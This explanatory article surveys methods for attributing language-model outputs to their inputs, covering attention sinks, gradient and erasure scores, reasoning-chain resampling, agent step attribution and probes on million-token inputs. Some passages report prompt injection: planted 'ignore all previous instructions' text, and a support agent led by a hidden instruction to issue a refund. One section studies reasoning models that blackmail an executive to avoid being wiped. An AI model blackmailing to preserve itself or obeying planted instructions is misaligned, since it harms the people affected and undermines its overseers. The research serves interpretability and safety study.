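- among 100,000 tokens: 148.4 / (148.4 + 99,999) ≈ 0.0015

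In both cases, the relevant token gets 148 times the weight of any other token. For it to keep a weight of 0.60 among 100,000 tokens, its score would have to rise to about 11.9. A model can learn larger scores, but Barbero and colleagues cite a proof by Veličković and colleagues (2024) that the gap between scores has an upper limit in a given model, so attention across the whole input must eventually spread out as the input gets longer.

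A token with a low weight can still be important, because the head multiplies each token's value vector by its weight before adding the results. If the first token has a weight of 0.80 and a value vector of length 0.1, it contributes a vector of length 0.08. A name with a weight of 0.05 and a value vector of length 4 contributes one of length 0.20. *Order in the Court* (2021), a comparison of explanation methods, lists a correction of this kind among the improvements that followed Jain and Wallace's critique. The corrected figure still measures only the size of a contribution at one layer. Later layers may amplify a small contribution or make little use of a large one, so researchers also use gradients and ablation to estimate the effect on the answer.

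Averaging attention weights over heads can also hide an important token. Llama-3.1-70B has 5,120 heads. If one head gives a token a weight of 0.9 and the others give it zero, the average is 0.00018, even if that one head determines the answer.

Newer designs might reduce the problem. Qiu and colleagues added a gate that lets a head output almost nothing, so it no longer needs a sink. In a model with 15 billion parameters, this cut the attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. Kimi K3 combines such gates with layers that replace softmax attention, and accepts a million tokens. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) plan to test whether the improvement holds in Kimi K3 at seven lengths from 4,000 to one million tokens, but they have not yet run the test. They will count the sink as fixed if the first token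 gets less than 5% of attention at every length, and as not fixed if it gets more than 20% at any.

The study's measurements come from models with about a million parameters, trained on sequences of 96 artificial tokens and tested on up to 768. The ordinary softmax model put 31.6% of its attention on the first token at 96 tokens and 12.6% at 768. Relative to an equal share, that is a rise from about 30 times to about 97 times. The 31.6% is an average of three training runs that differed only in their random seed and gave 45.5%, 8.9% and 40.5%. With a gate the average was 26.1%, but the runs vary too much to tell whether the gate had any effect. The gates in these models also stayed mostly open. The two models with a layer pattern like Kimi K3's never learned the task.

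Scoring the softmax model only on its final answer during training, instead of on every token, reduced the sink from 31.6% to 4.9%. This fits the idea that sinks form where a head must produce an output but has nothing useful to attend to. Accuracy barely changed, but at about 32% it was not far above the 25% a model would get by repeating any candidate answer in the text.

An attention heat map for Kimi K3 would be incomplete regardless of the size of the attention sink, because only 24 of the model's 93 layers compute softmax weights over positions. The other 69 compress earlier text into a fixed-size store, so they have no such weights to display.

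### Information stored on punctuation

Commas can carry information about the text, so attention to a comma may not be just another sink. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) trained a copy of a model to reconstruct all the text before a token from the original model's activations at that token. On passages from Wikipedia, this worked best for punctuation and words such as "the", and worst for nouns. As with any probing experiment, the result shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

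The authors therefore deleted such tokens from the input and measured accuracy on BABILong-4k, a test in which the relevant facts are scattered through up to 4,000 tokens of unrelated text. Stop words are common function words such as "the", "and" and "in". The last column gives the accuracy after GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, deleted only the stop words and punctuation that it classified as unnecessary to the meaning.

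| Model | Full text | No punctuation | No stop words | Neither | GPT-4o's deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42.0% | 37.7% | 33.4% | 32.2% | 38.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.3% | 32.2% | 32.4% | 31.4% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.8% | 35.9% | 33.1% | 30.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.6% | 33.3% | 32.6% | 32.2% | 30.8% |

On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, deleting punctuation lowered scores by only 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points, while deleting both punctuation and stop words lowered them by 4.0 to 7.9. Removing only articles from BABILong did not lower Llama-3-8B's score.

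These drops do not prove that the deleted tokens stored context. Deleting "in" or "on" can change what a sentence means, and text without punctuation differs from most of what the models saw in training. Two of the models also did worse with GPT-4o's selective deletions than when every stop word and punctuation mark was deleted, which is odd if the drops come from losing stored context.

Changing the activations while leaving the text intact avoids this confounder. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found a direction in activation space that runs from negative to positive sentiment. When they ablated it while a model classified film-review sentences, the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy. When they ablated it only at the commas, the model lost 36%, nearly half as much. If a model had been right 90% of the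 time on a two-way choice, its accuracy would fall to about 60% with the full ablation and 76% with the ablation at commas alone.

The sentiment came from earlier words, and the model gathered some of it at the commas, where later positions could use it. A heat map that highlights a comma may therefore correctly show where a head got its information but not which word that information came from. The weight also doesn't show whether a comma summarises the preceding clause or serves as a sink. To find out, a researcher could change the words before the comma and check whether the value at the comma changes, then patch in the new value and see whether the answer changes too.

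## Finding which example in a prompt the model used

Input attribution methods, unlike attention weights, try to measure directly how much an answer depended on each part of the prompt. To test one, a researcher needs prompts where they already know what the model had to use. Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) built such prompts from lists of examples in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* Language models can often work out a task from examples in the prompt without any change to their parameters, an ability researchers call in-context learning.

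This is one of their prompts, with ten examples and a question at the end:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| saw, 2 | saw, 4 |
| start, 2 | start, 4 |
| the, 2 | the, 4 |
| too, 2 | too, 4 |
| round, 2 | round, 4 |
| which, 1 | which, 3 |
| work, 2 | work, 4 |
| get, 2 | get, 4 |
| that, 2 | that, 4 |
| white, 2 | white, 4 |
| I, 3 | ? |

Nine of the examples fit both adding 2 to the number and doubling it. Only "which, 1" rules out doubling, which would give 2 instead of 3. The correct answer is therefore 5, whereas doubling would give 6. Multiplying by 3 would also fit "which, 1", so the model needs that example and any one of the others to identify the rule. A good attribution method should rank "which, 1" first, or at least in the top two.

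### Four scores and what they cost

Let q(X) be the probability that the model gives the answer after prompt X, xᵢ the list of numbers the model looks up for token i, and gᵢ the gradient of q with respect to xᵢ. A forward pass is one ordinary run of the model. One backward pass computes gᵢ for every token.

| Method | Score of token i | Cost for n tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | q(X) − q(X without i) | n + 1 forward passes |
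| Gradient norm | Sum of the absolute values in gᵢ | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| Gradient × input | gᵢ · xᵢ | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (average of gᵢ on the path from X′ to X) | 1 forward and 1 backward pass per step, often 50 steps |

Erasure, the leave-one-out method that Jain and Wallace used, is the most direct way to find which example the model used, but it needs one pass per token. At one second per pass, a prompt of 100,000 tokens would take about 28 hours. Gradient × input estimates the effect of shrinking xᵢ to zero, using the same linear assumption as attribution patching.

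Integrated gradients does not make that assumption. It averages the gradient along a path from a baseline prompt X′, usually all zeros, to the real prompt. Suppose the output equals x until x reaches 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient × input gives a score of 0, even though setting x to 0 would lower the output by 1. On the path from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5. Integrated gradients multiplies this average by the change in x, which is 2, and gets the correct score of 1.

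Ye and colleagues added up the token scores within each example. For erasure, they instead removed a whole example at once. For three of the methods, they replaced q with the probability of the right answer minus the probability of the answer under the other rule (5 and 6 above, respectively). They did not do this for integrated gradients, so its results are not quite comparable with the rest.

### Results on the ambiguous prompts

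The study used Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Gemma-2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion, and Mistral-7B. Five tasks had two possible rules, and in a sixth the model only had to look up a value given earlier in the prompt. The researchers first trained the models on each task to use the deciding example, and counted only prompts that a model answered correctly. Models without this training showed similar patterns. With ten examples, a random guess would rank the deciding example first 10% of the time and in the top two 20% of the time.

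Erasure did best overall, followed by the plain gradient norm. Integrated gradients takes the most computation of the three gradient methods but was the least accurate of them on all six tasks. Attention weights mostly failed. On three of the tasks no method did well, even though the rules were as simple as "true if the verb ends in -ing".

Even erasure often missed the deciding example. To find out why, the authors deleted that example and checked which rule Gemma-2-2B then followed:

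| Task: rule A or rule B | Correct without the deciding example, if A is right | Same, if B is right | Erasure ranks the example first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter in a fixed place, or the odd one out | 98.0% | 0.5% | 56.0% |
| Add, or multiply | 34.5% | 65.5% | 92.2% |
| "Like", or a city | 100.0% | 0.0% | 50.3% |
| Verb in "-ing", or "The" at the start | 98.0% | 2.0% | 50.0% |
| An adjective, or title case | 68.5% | 31.5% | 51.1% |

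On three tasks the model almost always defaulted to rule A. When A was the right rule, deleting the deciding example left the answer unchanged, so that example's erasure score was close to zero. Rule A was right in half the prompts, which explains why erasure succeeded about half the time. This default doesn't explain the last row, where the model was split between the two rules about as evenly as on the add-or-multiply task but erasure did far worse.

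The test counts these cases as failures of erasure, but they may not be failures. If a model would have followed rule A anyway, it may not have used the deciding example, and then a low score would be correct. The prompts guarantee that a reader needs that example to be sure of the rule, but not that a model with a default rule relies on it.

Larger models were generally harder to explain with gradients, but asking the model to name the most helpful example worked better on them, especially on the lookup task. As the number of examples in Gemma-2-2B's prompt rose from 10 to 50 to 100, the gradient methods stayed about as accurate or improved, even though the chance of the right example landing in the top two by luck fell from 20% to 2%. The model's own choice of example became steadily less accurate. The gradient results are encouraging for long inputs, but a hundred of these short examples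 come to only around a thousand tokens. When a version of Gemma-2-27B wrote out its reasoning before answering, erasure put the deciding example in the top two only 17.4% of the time, which is below chance.

The results also depended on the deciding example's position in the prompt, and the effect of position differed by task and method. Backward passes also limited the size of the models because they have to keep many intermediate results in memory, and the authors did not have the computing resources to include Llama-2-70B.

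### Removing random sets of sentences

For a long document, a researcher can use fewer model runs by scoring sentences instead of tokens and by removing many sentences at a time. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) does both. It looks for the sentences that caused an answer, which are not always the ones that support it. If a model misreads a sentence and gives a false answer, that sentence caused the answer but doesn't support it.

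The method works as follows:

1. Have the model answer a question about the document, and keep that answer fixed.
2. Delete a random set of sentences, each with a chance of one half, and compute the probability p of the same answer.
3. Convert p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value, whereas p has to stay between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 32 times.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences were present: b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d, where vⱼ is 1 if sentence j was present and 0 if not. The weight wⱼ is the score of sentence j.

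In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. Leave-one-out would need 98 runs on shortened texts, while ContextCite used 32. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights from 32 measurements, because infinitely many sets of weights fit them equally well. ContextCite therefore uses LASSO, a form of regression that adds a penalty proportional to Σ|wⱼ| and so sets most weights to exactly zero. This is reasonable if only a few sentences matter. The ContextCite paper tests this assumption by counting the sentences whose removal changed the probability of the answer by at least a factor of two. There were usually few, even in long texts. Two sentences accounted for most of the Antarctica answer, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of their separate effects.

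The tests used Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. The models answered questions about Wikipedia articles, answered questions that require several documents, and summarized news. With 32 runs, the sentences the method ranked highest affected the answer at least as much as those chosen by leave-one-out, gradient norm, attention or similarity of meaning. The method needs only the probability of a given answer, not access to the model's parameters, but it doesn't show which words within a sentence mattered.

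Another way to save computation is to run the deletions on a smaller model and assume that the large model depends on the same passages. *AttriBoT* (2024) reports that the smaller this model was, the less its scores matched the large model's.

### Jacobian Scopes

Gradients remain the cheapest option when a researcher wants a score for every token. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, start from the final list of numbers y, which the model converts into scores for the next token. The Jacobian Jₜ is a table of how each number in y responds to each number in xₜ. Computing the whole table for a model with a width of 2,048 would take 2,048 backward passes. The authors instead choose one direction v in the space of y and compute

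influence of token t = ‖vᵀJₜ‖

which takes a single backward pass for all tokens. The choice of v determines what the score explains:

- Semantic Scope uses the direction that raises the logit of a chosen word. In one sentence, it traced Llama-3.2's prediction of "liberal" to "Columbia" and of "conservative" to "the South".
- Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small change in y alters the whole set of next-token probabilities most. It is suited to translation, where several next words may be acceptable.
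- Temperature Scope uses the direction of y itself. A longer y makes the prediction more confident, so this score shows which tokens the model's confidence depends on.

On an Nvidia RTX A4000, the backward pass for one example took 0.027 seconds and the forward pass took 0.069. The scores were tested by replacing the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and combining the resulting falls in the log-probability of the correct word. These are the results on LAMBADA, a set of passages whose last word is hard to guess without the wider context. A higher number means the method found tokens that mattered more to the prediction.

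| Method | Llama-3.2 1B | Llama-3.2 3B | Gemma-3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.10 | 0.67 | 1.43 |
| Gradient × input | 1.28 | 1.12 | 1.70 |
| Semantic Scope | 1.30 | 1.16 | 1.78 |
| Temperature Scope | 1.32 | 1.17 | 1.78 |
| Fisher Scope | 1.32 | 1.17 | 1.81 |

Across six models and two datasets, Fisher Scope matched or beat the two older methods without any information about which word was correct, though its lead over the better of them was at most 0.11. Semantic Scope is nearly the same as the plain gradient norm, so these results support the finding of Ye and colleagues that a simple gradient can beat integrated gradients, this time on natural text. But the largest of the six models has only 4 billion parameters, and the method describes only small changes to a token, whereas removing a token is a large change.

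### HETA and the cost of longer inputs

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, try to correct for this with a score that has three parts:

score of token i = M(i) × (½ S(i) + ½ K(i))

M(i) is the token's share of the information that reaches the predicted position through attention, accounting for the size of the value vectors. S(i) measures the curvature with respect to the token's numbers. K(i) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, to compare the model's predictions with and without the token.

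The curvature comes from the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives. For 2,048 tokens in GPT-J, a model with a width of 4,096, that table would have about 70 trillion entries. The method therefore estimates each token's part of the Hessian by multiplying the Hessian by random vectors, which doesn't require computing the full table. The paper's motivating example is a function that is flat until its input passes a threshold. Below the threshold, the gradient is zero even though a large enough change to the input would alter the output. The second derivatives are also zero there, so curvature would not help in this example.

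The full method is slow on long inputs. In the paper's own test, it took 1,230 seconds per 1,000 examples at 2,048 tokens. Splitting the input into overlapping windows of 512 tokens cut this to 690 seconds but lowered the quality score, which measures how much the model's prediction worsens when the top-ranked tokens are deleted, from 0.58 to 0.54. A further approximation of the Hessian reduced the time to 580 seconds, with a score of 0.55. The paper acknowledges that windows can miss an effect that depends on tokens in different windows. This matters most in long documents, where a definition may be many pages away from the sentence that uses it.

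These figures need independent confirmation. Another table in the paper gives 1,280 seconds and scores of 0.60 and 0.56 for what appears to be the same comparison. The runtimes are also hard to reconcile with the published method, which masks every token in turn. For the smallest model in the study, with 3 billion parameters, masking 2,047 tokens would take about 40 seconds per example on the Nvidia A100 used, even at the chip's top speed and without recomputing the positions before each masked token. The paper reports 1.23 seconds. It also gives HETA a score of 4.80 on a measure that can't exceed 1, because it is the share of attribution on relevant text minus the share on irrelevant text.

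### Tokens that matter only together

All these methods give each token or sentence one number, which can't describe parts that depend on each other. Suppose two parts of a prompt affect the probability of an answer in one of three ways. The probabilities here are made up:

| | Same fact stated twice | Two facts, both needed | Two negations that cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts kept | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
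| Only one kept | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Neither kept | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Leave-one-out score of each part | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Weight of each part in the best linear fit | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

Leave-one-out gives a repeated fact no credit, because the other copy remains when one is removed. It also can't distinguish the second case from the third, even though removing both negations in the third does no harm. A linear fit like ContextCite's can't distinguish the first case from the second, and it gives the negations no credit. The prompts of Ye and colleagues resemble the second case, since the deciding example reveals the rule only in combination with another.

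Testing combinations of tokens as well would take many more runs. A prompt of 1,000 tokens has 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. At one second per run, the pairs would take almost six days and the triples more than five years. An earlier framework for measuring such interactions did not scale beyond about 20 parts, according to *ProxySPEX* (2025).

*SPEX* (2025) avoids testing every combination by assuming that few of them matter. It uses a Fourier transform for functions of yes-or-no inputs. Let sᵢ be 1 if part i is present and −1 if it is absent. Any function of two parts can then be written as

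f = c₀ + c₁s₁ + c₂s₂ + c₁₂s₁s₂

In the three cases above, the interaction term c₁₂ is −0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, so it distinguishes them. With 1,000 parts there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such terms, one for each possible set of parts. If only a few are large, an algorithm can find them without measuring the rest.

The algorithm removes parts in chosen patterns instead of at random, so that the terms fall into known groups and each measurement gives the sum of a group. When a group contains a single large term, the algorithm uses related patterns of removal to identify which parts belong to that term. It then subtracts the term from the other measurements, which may leave another group with only one large term, and repeats the process.

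SPEX modifies an existing algorithm of this kind, whose original form failed on all the problems in the paper. It leaves the theoretical analysis to future work. SPEX uses Fourier terms because small errors stay small in them. A more intuitive measure is what a set of parts adds when all of them are present, but for ten parts, calculating it means adding and subtracting 1,024 outputs. If the errors in those outputs are independent, the error of the result is 32 times that of a single output.

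The method works with about 1,000 words or sentences and produces a short list of sets with their terms. A researcher can use this list to calculate other common scores, including Shapley values, which average a part's effect over all the orders in which the parts could be added.

*ProxySPEX* needs about a tenth as many runs of the language model. It also assumes that interactions are hierarchical, meaning that when a set of parts has a large effect, smaller sets within it usually do too. It removes random sets of parts, records the model's output and trains an ensemble of decision trees to predict that output. It then calculates the Fourier terms of the trees without running the language model again, and uses the largest terms as the explanation.

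This can fail on the cancelling negations. Their effect is sparse because it needs only one interaction term, but it isn't hierarchical because neither negation has an effect on average. A decision tree usually splits first on the single part that most improves its predictions, and neither negation would improve them alone. *ProxySPEX* acknowledges that its method does worse on interactions that are sparse but not hierarchical.

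Sparsity can also fail. If a document states the same fact ten times and the answer changes only when every copy is missing, the effect is spread equally over 1,023 small terms, counting both single-part and interaction terms. Random deletion would remove all ten copies only once in 1,024 runs. Long documents, where an efficient search would be most useful, often repeat their main points, so this problem may be common in them.

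### Why natural prompts rarely have a known answer

Ye and colleagues used artificial tasks because ordinary prompts seldom have a single deciding example. Several examples may each be enough to identify the task, and then there is no correct way to rank them. A model may also answer from what it learned in training instead of from the examples. If someone asks for the capital of France and supplies an encyclopedia article, the answer "Paris" doesn't show that the model used the article.

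Labels can't show which text the model used either, since they record which text a reader would need. For part of their evaluation, Pramanik and colleagues joined an irrelevant story to a science passage containing the answer to a question, and had GPT-4o and GPT-5 mark the words needed to answer it. A method that agrees with those labels has found good evidence for the answer, but the model being studied may have relied on something else.

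Most researchers therefore test attribution by deleting the top-ranked text and measuring the effect. This test favours methods that also work by deletion. Leave-one-out removes each sentence in turn and measures the effect, so no other method can beat it at finding the one sentence whose removal matters most. Ye and colleagues acknowledge a similar bias towards erasure in their own prompts.

The cause of a model's answer is fairly clear when someone has planted it in a natural document. Cohen-Wang and colleagues inserted hidden instructions into documents, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions, and looked at cases where the model obeyed. Their method, ContextCite, ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. This problem is easier than most because one passage determines the whole answer and nothing else in the document would have produced it.

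## Finding which sentences matter in a long chain of reasoning

In most of those tests, people supplied the text before the model began its answer, but a reasoning model writes much of the text it relies on. Developers train such models to work through a problem in writing before answering, and each token of this chain of thought becomes part of the input for the next. If the final answer is wrong, the mistake may come from a remark thousands of tokens earlier that influenced everything after it.

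Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, looked for the sentences that most influenced the rest of a chain of reasoning. They chose sentences as the unit because a single token is seldom a step in an argument, while a paragraph often contains several steps. Using sentences also leaves fewer candidates to examine, since the average chain in their study had 4,208 tokens but 144 sentences.

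They studied R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They ran it ten times on each of 1,000 mathematics problems and picked ten hard ones it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. On a problem the model always solves, changing one sentence would rarely change the answer. For each chosen problem, they kept one chain that ended in the right answer and one that did not.

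### Resampling from one sentence onward

One of the problems is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19. Each of the five base-16 digits corresponds to four binary digits, which makes 20, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count. The model first settled on 20. In sentence 13 it proposed converting the number to decimal instead, which eventually led it to 19.

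An older method interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. This gives sentence 13 no credit, because at that point the model has only proposed the conversion and has not done it. Bogdan and colleagues let the model finish instead:

1. Delete the sentence and everything after it, and have the model continue from there to a final answer. Repeat this 100 times.
2. Do the same with the sentence kept.
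3. From the first set, discard the continuations that begin with a sentence of much the same meaning as the deleted one.
4. Compare the final answers in the two sets.

For step 3, a small model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and the researchers compute the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. They keep a continuation if the similarity is below 0.8, the median in their data. One of the replacements for sentence 13 was also a proposal to convert to decimal first, so counting it as a removal would have hidden part of the sentence's effect.

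The score in step 4 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

importance = Σₐ p′(a) · log(p′(a) / p(a))

Here p(a) is the share of continuations that give answer a when the model keeps the sentence, and p′(a) is the share when it writes something different in its place. Suppose the model answers 19 in 80% of continuations with the sentence and in 30% without it, and answers 20 in the rest. With natural logarithms, the score is 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2) ≈ 0.58. A sentence that makes no difference scores 0. The score is never negative, so it doesn't show whether the sentence helped or hurt.

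GPT-4o sorted the sentences into eight types. Plans and expressions of uncertainty, such as "Wait, I made a mistake", mattered most. Calculations made up a third of all sentences and had ranked first under the older method, but they mattered less here. This makes sense if a plan largely determines the arithmetic that follows. The pattern was similar in a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, though that test used the same ten problems.

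The scores are also noisy. With 100 continuations, a share near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points. If only ten continuations remain after step 3, the standard error rises to 16 points, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates from fewer than ten are unreliable.

Taking more samples would be expensive. For a chain of 100 sentences, with 100 continuations of 2,000 tokens from each, the model has to generate

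100 × 100 × 2,000 = 20 million tokens.

This assumes using each continuation twice, since the continuations that keep sentence 12 are also the ones that lack sentence 13. The number of tokens grows with the square of the chain's length. A chain ten times as long has ten times as many sentences, and each continuation is about ten times as long, so it would take 2 billion tokens.

### Two cheaper methods based on attention

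Attention weights are available without generating new text. Bogdan and colleagues averaged each head's weights over all pairs of tokens in two sentences, then calculated how much attention each sentence received from those at least four sentences later. Some heads concentrated their attention on a few sentences. The researchers call these receiver heads and identify them by kurtosis, a measure of how much a few extreme values dominate a set of numbers. Heads with high kurtosis on half of the problems tended to have high kurtosis on the other half, with a correlation of 0.67.

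Receiver heads attended most to plans, expressions of uncertainty and checks of earlier work. To test whether these heads matter more than others, the researchers switched off heads of both kinds and measured accuracy on 32 problems. With no heads switched off, the model was right 64.1% of the time.

| Heads switched off, out of 1,920 | Receiver heads | Other heads in the same layers |
|---|---|---|
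| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

The difference at 256 heads is well within the margin of error. At 512 it is statistically significant, but removing more than a quarter of all heads damages the model regardless of which ones are removed. A sentence's position also affects its score, because sentences near the start compete with few others for attention at first, while sentences near the end are close to all the text that follows them.

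The third method, attention suppression, blocks later tokens from attending to one sentence, in every layer and head, and measures how much the predictions for each later sentence change. Because the text stays the same, this isolates the direct effect of one sentence on another, whereas resampling also includes the effects of everything the sentence led the model to write. In the binary-digits problem, suppression linked the model's early doubt about 20 to the point where it wrote that two answers conflicted, and to its later explanation that leading zeros don't count. The drawback is that the model never had to process text with such gaps in training.

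The methods agreed only weakly. The average rank correlation between resampling and suppression was 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five places apart, and the average between resampling and receiver heads was 0.22. The correlations were positive in nearly all of the 20 chains, so the agreement is unlikely to be chance. Bogdan and colleagues consider it substantial, given the sampling noise and the fact that the methods measure different effects. But a correlation of 0.2 means that one ranking accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the other. Sentences that checked earlier work, for example, received a lot of attention but had low importance in resampling. A researcher who used attention instead of resampling to save computation would often pick different sentences.

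### When the model restates a deleted idea

Suppose the model doesn't propose the decimal conversion at sentence 13 but does at sentence 20. The answer is still 19, so the deleted sentence gets a score near zero even though the answer depended on the conversion. A fact stated twice in a document causes the same problem for leave-one-out, except that here the second copy doesn't exist until the model writes it. The filter in step 3 can't catch this repetition because it checks only the first new sentence.

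Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, search the whole continuation for a sentence close in meaning to the deleted one. If they find one, they resample from that point, and they repeat this until no similar sentence appears. They call the number of rounds the sentence's resilience. They also calculate a stricter importance score, using only continuations that contain no similar sentence.

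The study applied this method to a scenario from earlier safety research. A model that handles a company's email learns that an executive plans to wipe the model that afternoon and is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose him. The study took 20 chains of reasoning that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models, and generated 100 continuations from each sentence.

Sentences such as "My primary goal is survival", which look like the motive, had the lowest resilience of any type. They disappeared after about one to four rounds, and their importance on the stricter score was only 0.001 to 0.003. Plans stood out on that score, although the ordinary score had been about the same for every type of sentence.

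The high score for plans is partly built into the method. A chain that never mentions a plan to blackmail will rarely end in blackmail, so selecting such chains mostly selects cases without blackmail. The result for survival sentences is more convincing because, in a separate test, inserting such sentences barely changed how often the models resorted to blackmail. Macar and colleagues still don't rule out self-preservation as a motive, because they studied only the written text and the activations may contain something the text omits.

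Another problem with inserting sentences is that a model may ignore text it would not have written itself. Researchers compared handwritten insertions with sentences the model produced at the same point, resampling until one expressed the meaning they wanted, such as doubt. In the blackmail scenario, the handwritten sentences had little effect on the outcome, while the model's own reduced blackmail by up to 100%. Judging by the text just after the insertion, the model did not react to 24.5% of the handwritten sentences and 11.4% of its own. On mathematics problems, it did not react to 9.2% of the handwritten sentences and 32.3% of its own, so the advantage of resampled sentences depends on the task.

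Sometimes no single sentence is decisive. The researchers gave DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as that a professor thinks the answer is B. For each of 40 questions where the hint worked, they took a chain of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied its first sentence into a prompt without the hint, then its first two, and so on, and had the model finish 100 times from each point. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as they copied more of the chain. With the hint, the model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often. The hint had slightly biased many steps, so ranking sentences by importance would describe its effect poorly.

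A model could also have written many other chains of thought for the same prompt. Macar and colleagues studied how Qwen3-8B screens résumés by generating 500 chains for each version of a résumé and resampling only once from each sentence. They then grouped similar sentences and averaged their effects. For one candidate, sentences noting that he was bilingual in English and Spanish lowered the chance of an interview by 5.9 percentage points. This result describes the model's tendency across many chains, which 100 continuations of a single chain could not establish.

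Even short answers with the same meaning can depend on different features inside the model. Cho, Roh and Kim (2026) found this in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* when they sampled 500 answers to each question from Qwen3-8B. A circuit traced for one answer might therefore not explain another with the same meaning.

### Which step an agent's action came from

An agent is a language model that acts over many steps using tools such as search or email. Its transcript contains instructions, the model's decisions, tool results and stored notes. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the purchase, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. It makes the decision in the second step, before it issues the refund in the third.

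Shah's method returns to a step, lets the model choose again and runs the rest many times. This creates a problem. Suppose the agent decides to give the refund 30% of the time, and everything after that decision is automatic.

| Step | Refunds if the agent repeats this step and all later ones | Refunds if this step stays and the agent repeats only later ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up the purchase | 30% | 30% |
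| 2. Decide to refund | 30% | 100% |
| 3. Issue the refund | 100% | 100% |

The refund happened in the original run. Repeating step 1, the purchase lookup, prevents the refund 70% of the time, but only because the agent then also repeats the decision in step 2. Shah therefore picks the last step whose repetition still has a clear effect, which is step 2. Bogdan and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing the two columns, which differ by 0, 70 and 0 percentage points.

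When a failure occurs only if two steps both go wrong, Shah divides the blame using Shapley values. In a simulated case, the two steps received 0.44 and 0.45, and the values for all steps added up to 0.909, close to the correct total of 0.91. All the tests against a known cause used simulations, and the demonstrations used mock tools. Repeating steps with real tools could send emails or pay refunds again.

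*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) rejects deleting a step, even though this avoids generating a new one, because the agent would face a situation unlike those it normally meets. The paper also notes that a step can have almost no direct effect on the outcome but a large total effect, because it changed the agent's later choices. CausalFlow, a method described in the survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), instead replaces a step in a failed run with a better one and checks whether the agent then succeeds.

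Reading the transcript takes less computation than rerunning it, and a language model can do the reading. But according to Shah, this approach found the responsible step at best only about 14% of the time on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark. Newer benchmarks cover more than failures. For *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1,300 transcripts of completed tasks, unsafe actions and refusals. A language model helped label one root cause in each, and people reviewed the labels. For some unsafe actions, the labels also include the steps that led from the root cause to the action.

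Researchers do not agree on which step counts as responsible. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the root cause of an unsafe action is a tool result containing planted instructions. Shah's resampling would point to a decision by the model, because the planted text stays in place each time the model chooses again. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) defines the responsible step as the earliest one that commits the agent to an action, while Shah looks for the last one at which a different choice could still prevent it. A method could therefore score badly on one of these benchmarks even if it is right about what the agent would have done.

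### Probes on texts of a million tokens

A probe takes much less compute than resampling because it reads activations the model has already computed. But it produces a score at every position, and a user usually wants one verdict on the whole text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, when they trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

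Most of their probes learned only from short texts. The researchers then tested them on long ones, which they made by combining a request with the code of several software projects. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the harmful ones, the request came at the start, at the end or just before the last project. The researchers compared several ways of combining, or pooling, the scores:

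- The mean gives every position equal weight.
- An attention probe takes a weighted average, with learned softmax weights.
- An exponential moving average adds half of the current score to half of the previous average, and the probe reports the highest value it reaches.
- MultiMax has several heads. It takes the highest score from each and adds them up.
- The rolling-window probe computes an attention-weighted average for every run of ten tokens and reports the highest.

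| Probe | Attacks missed in long texts | False alarms on long texts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Exponential moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% |
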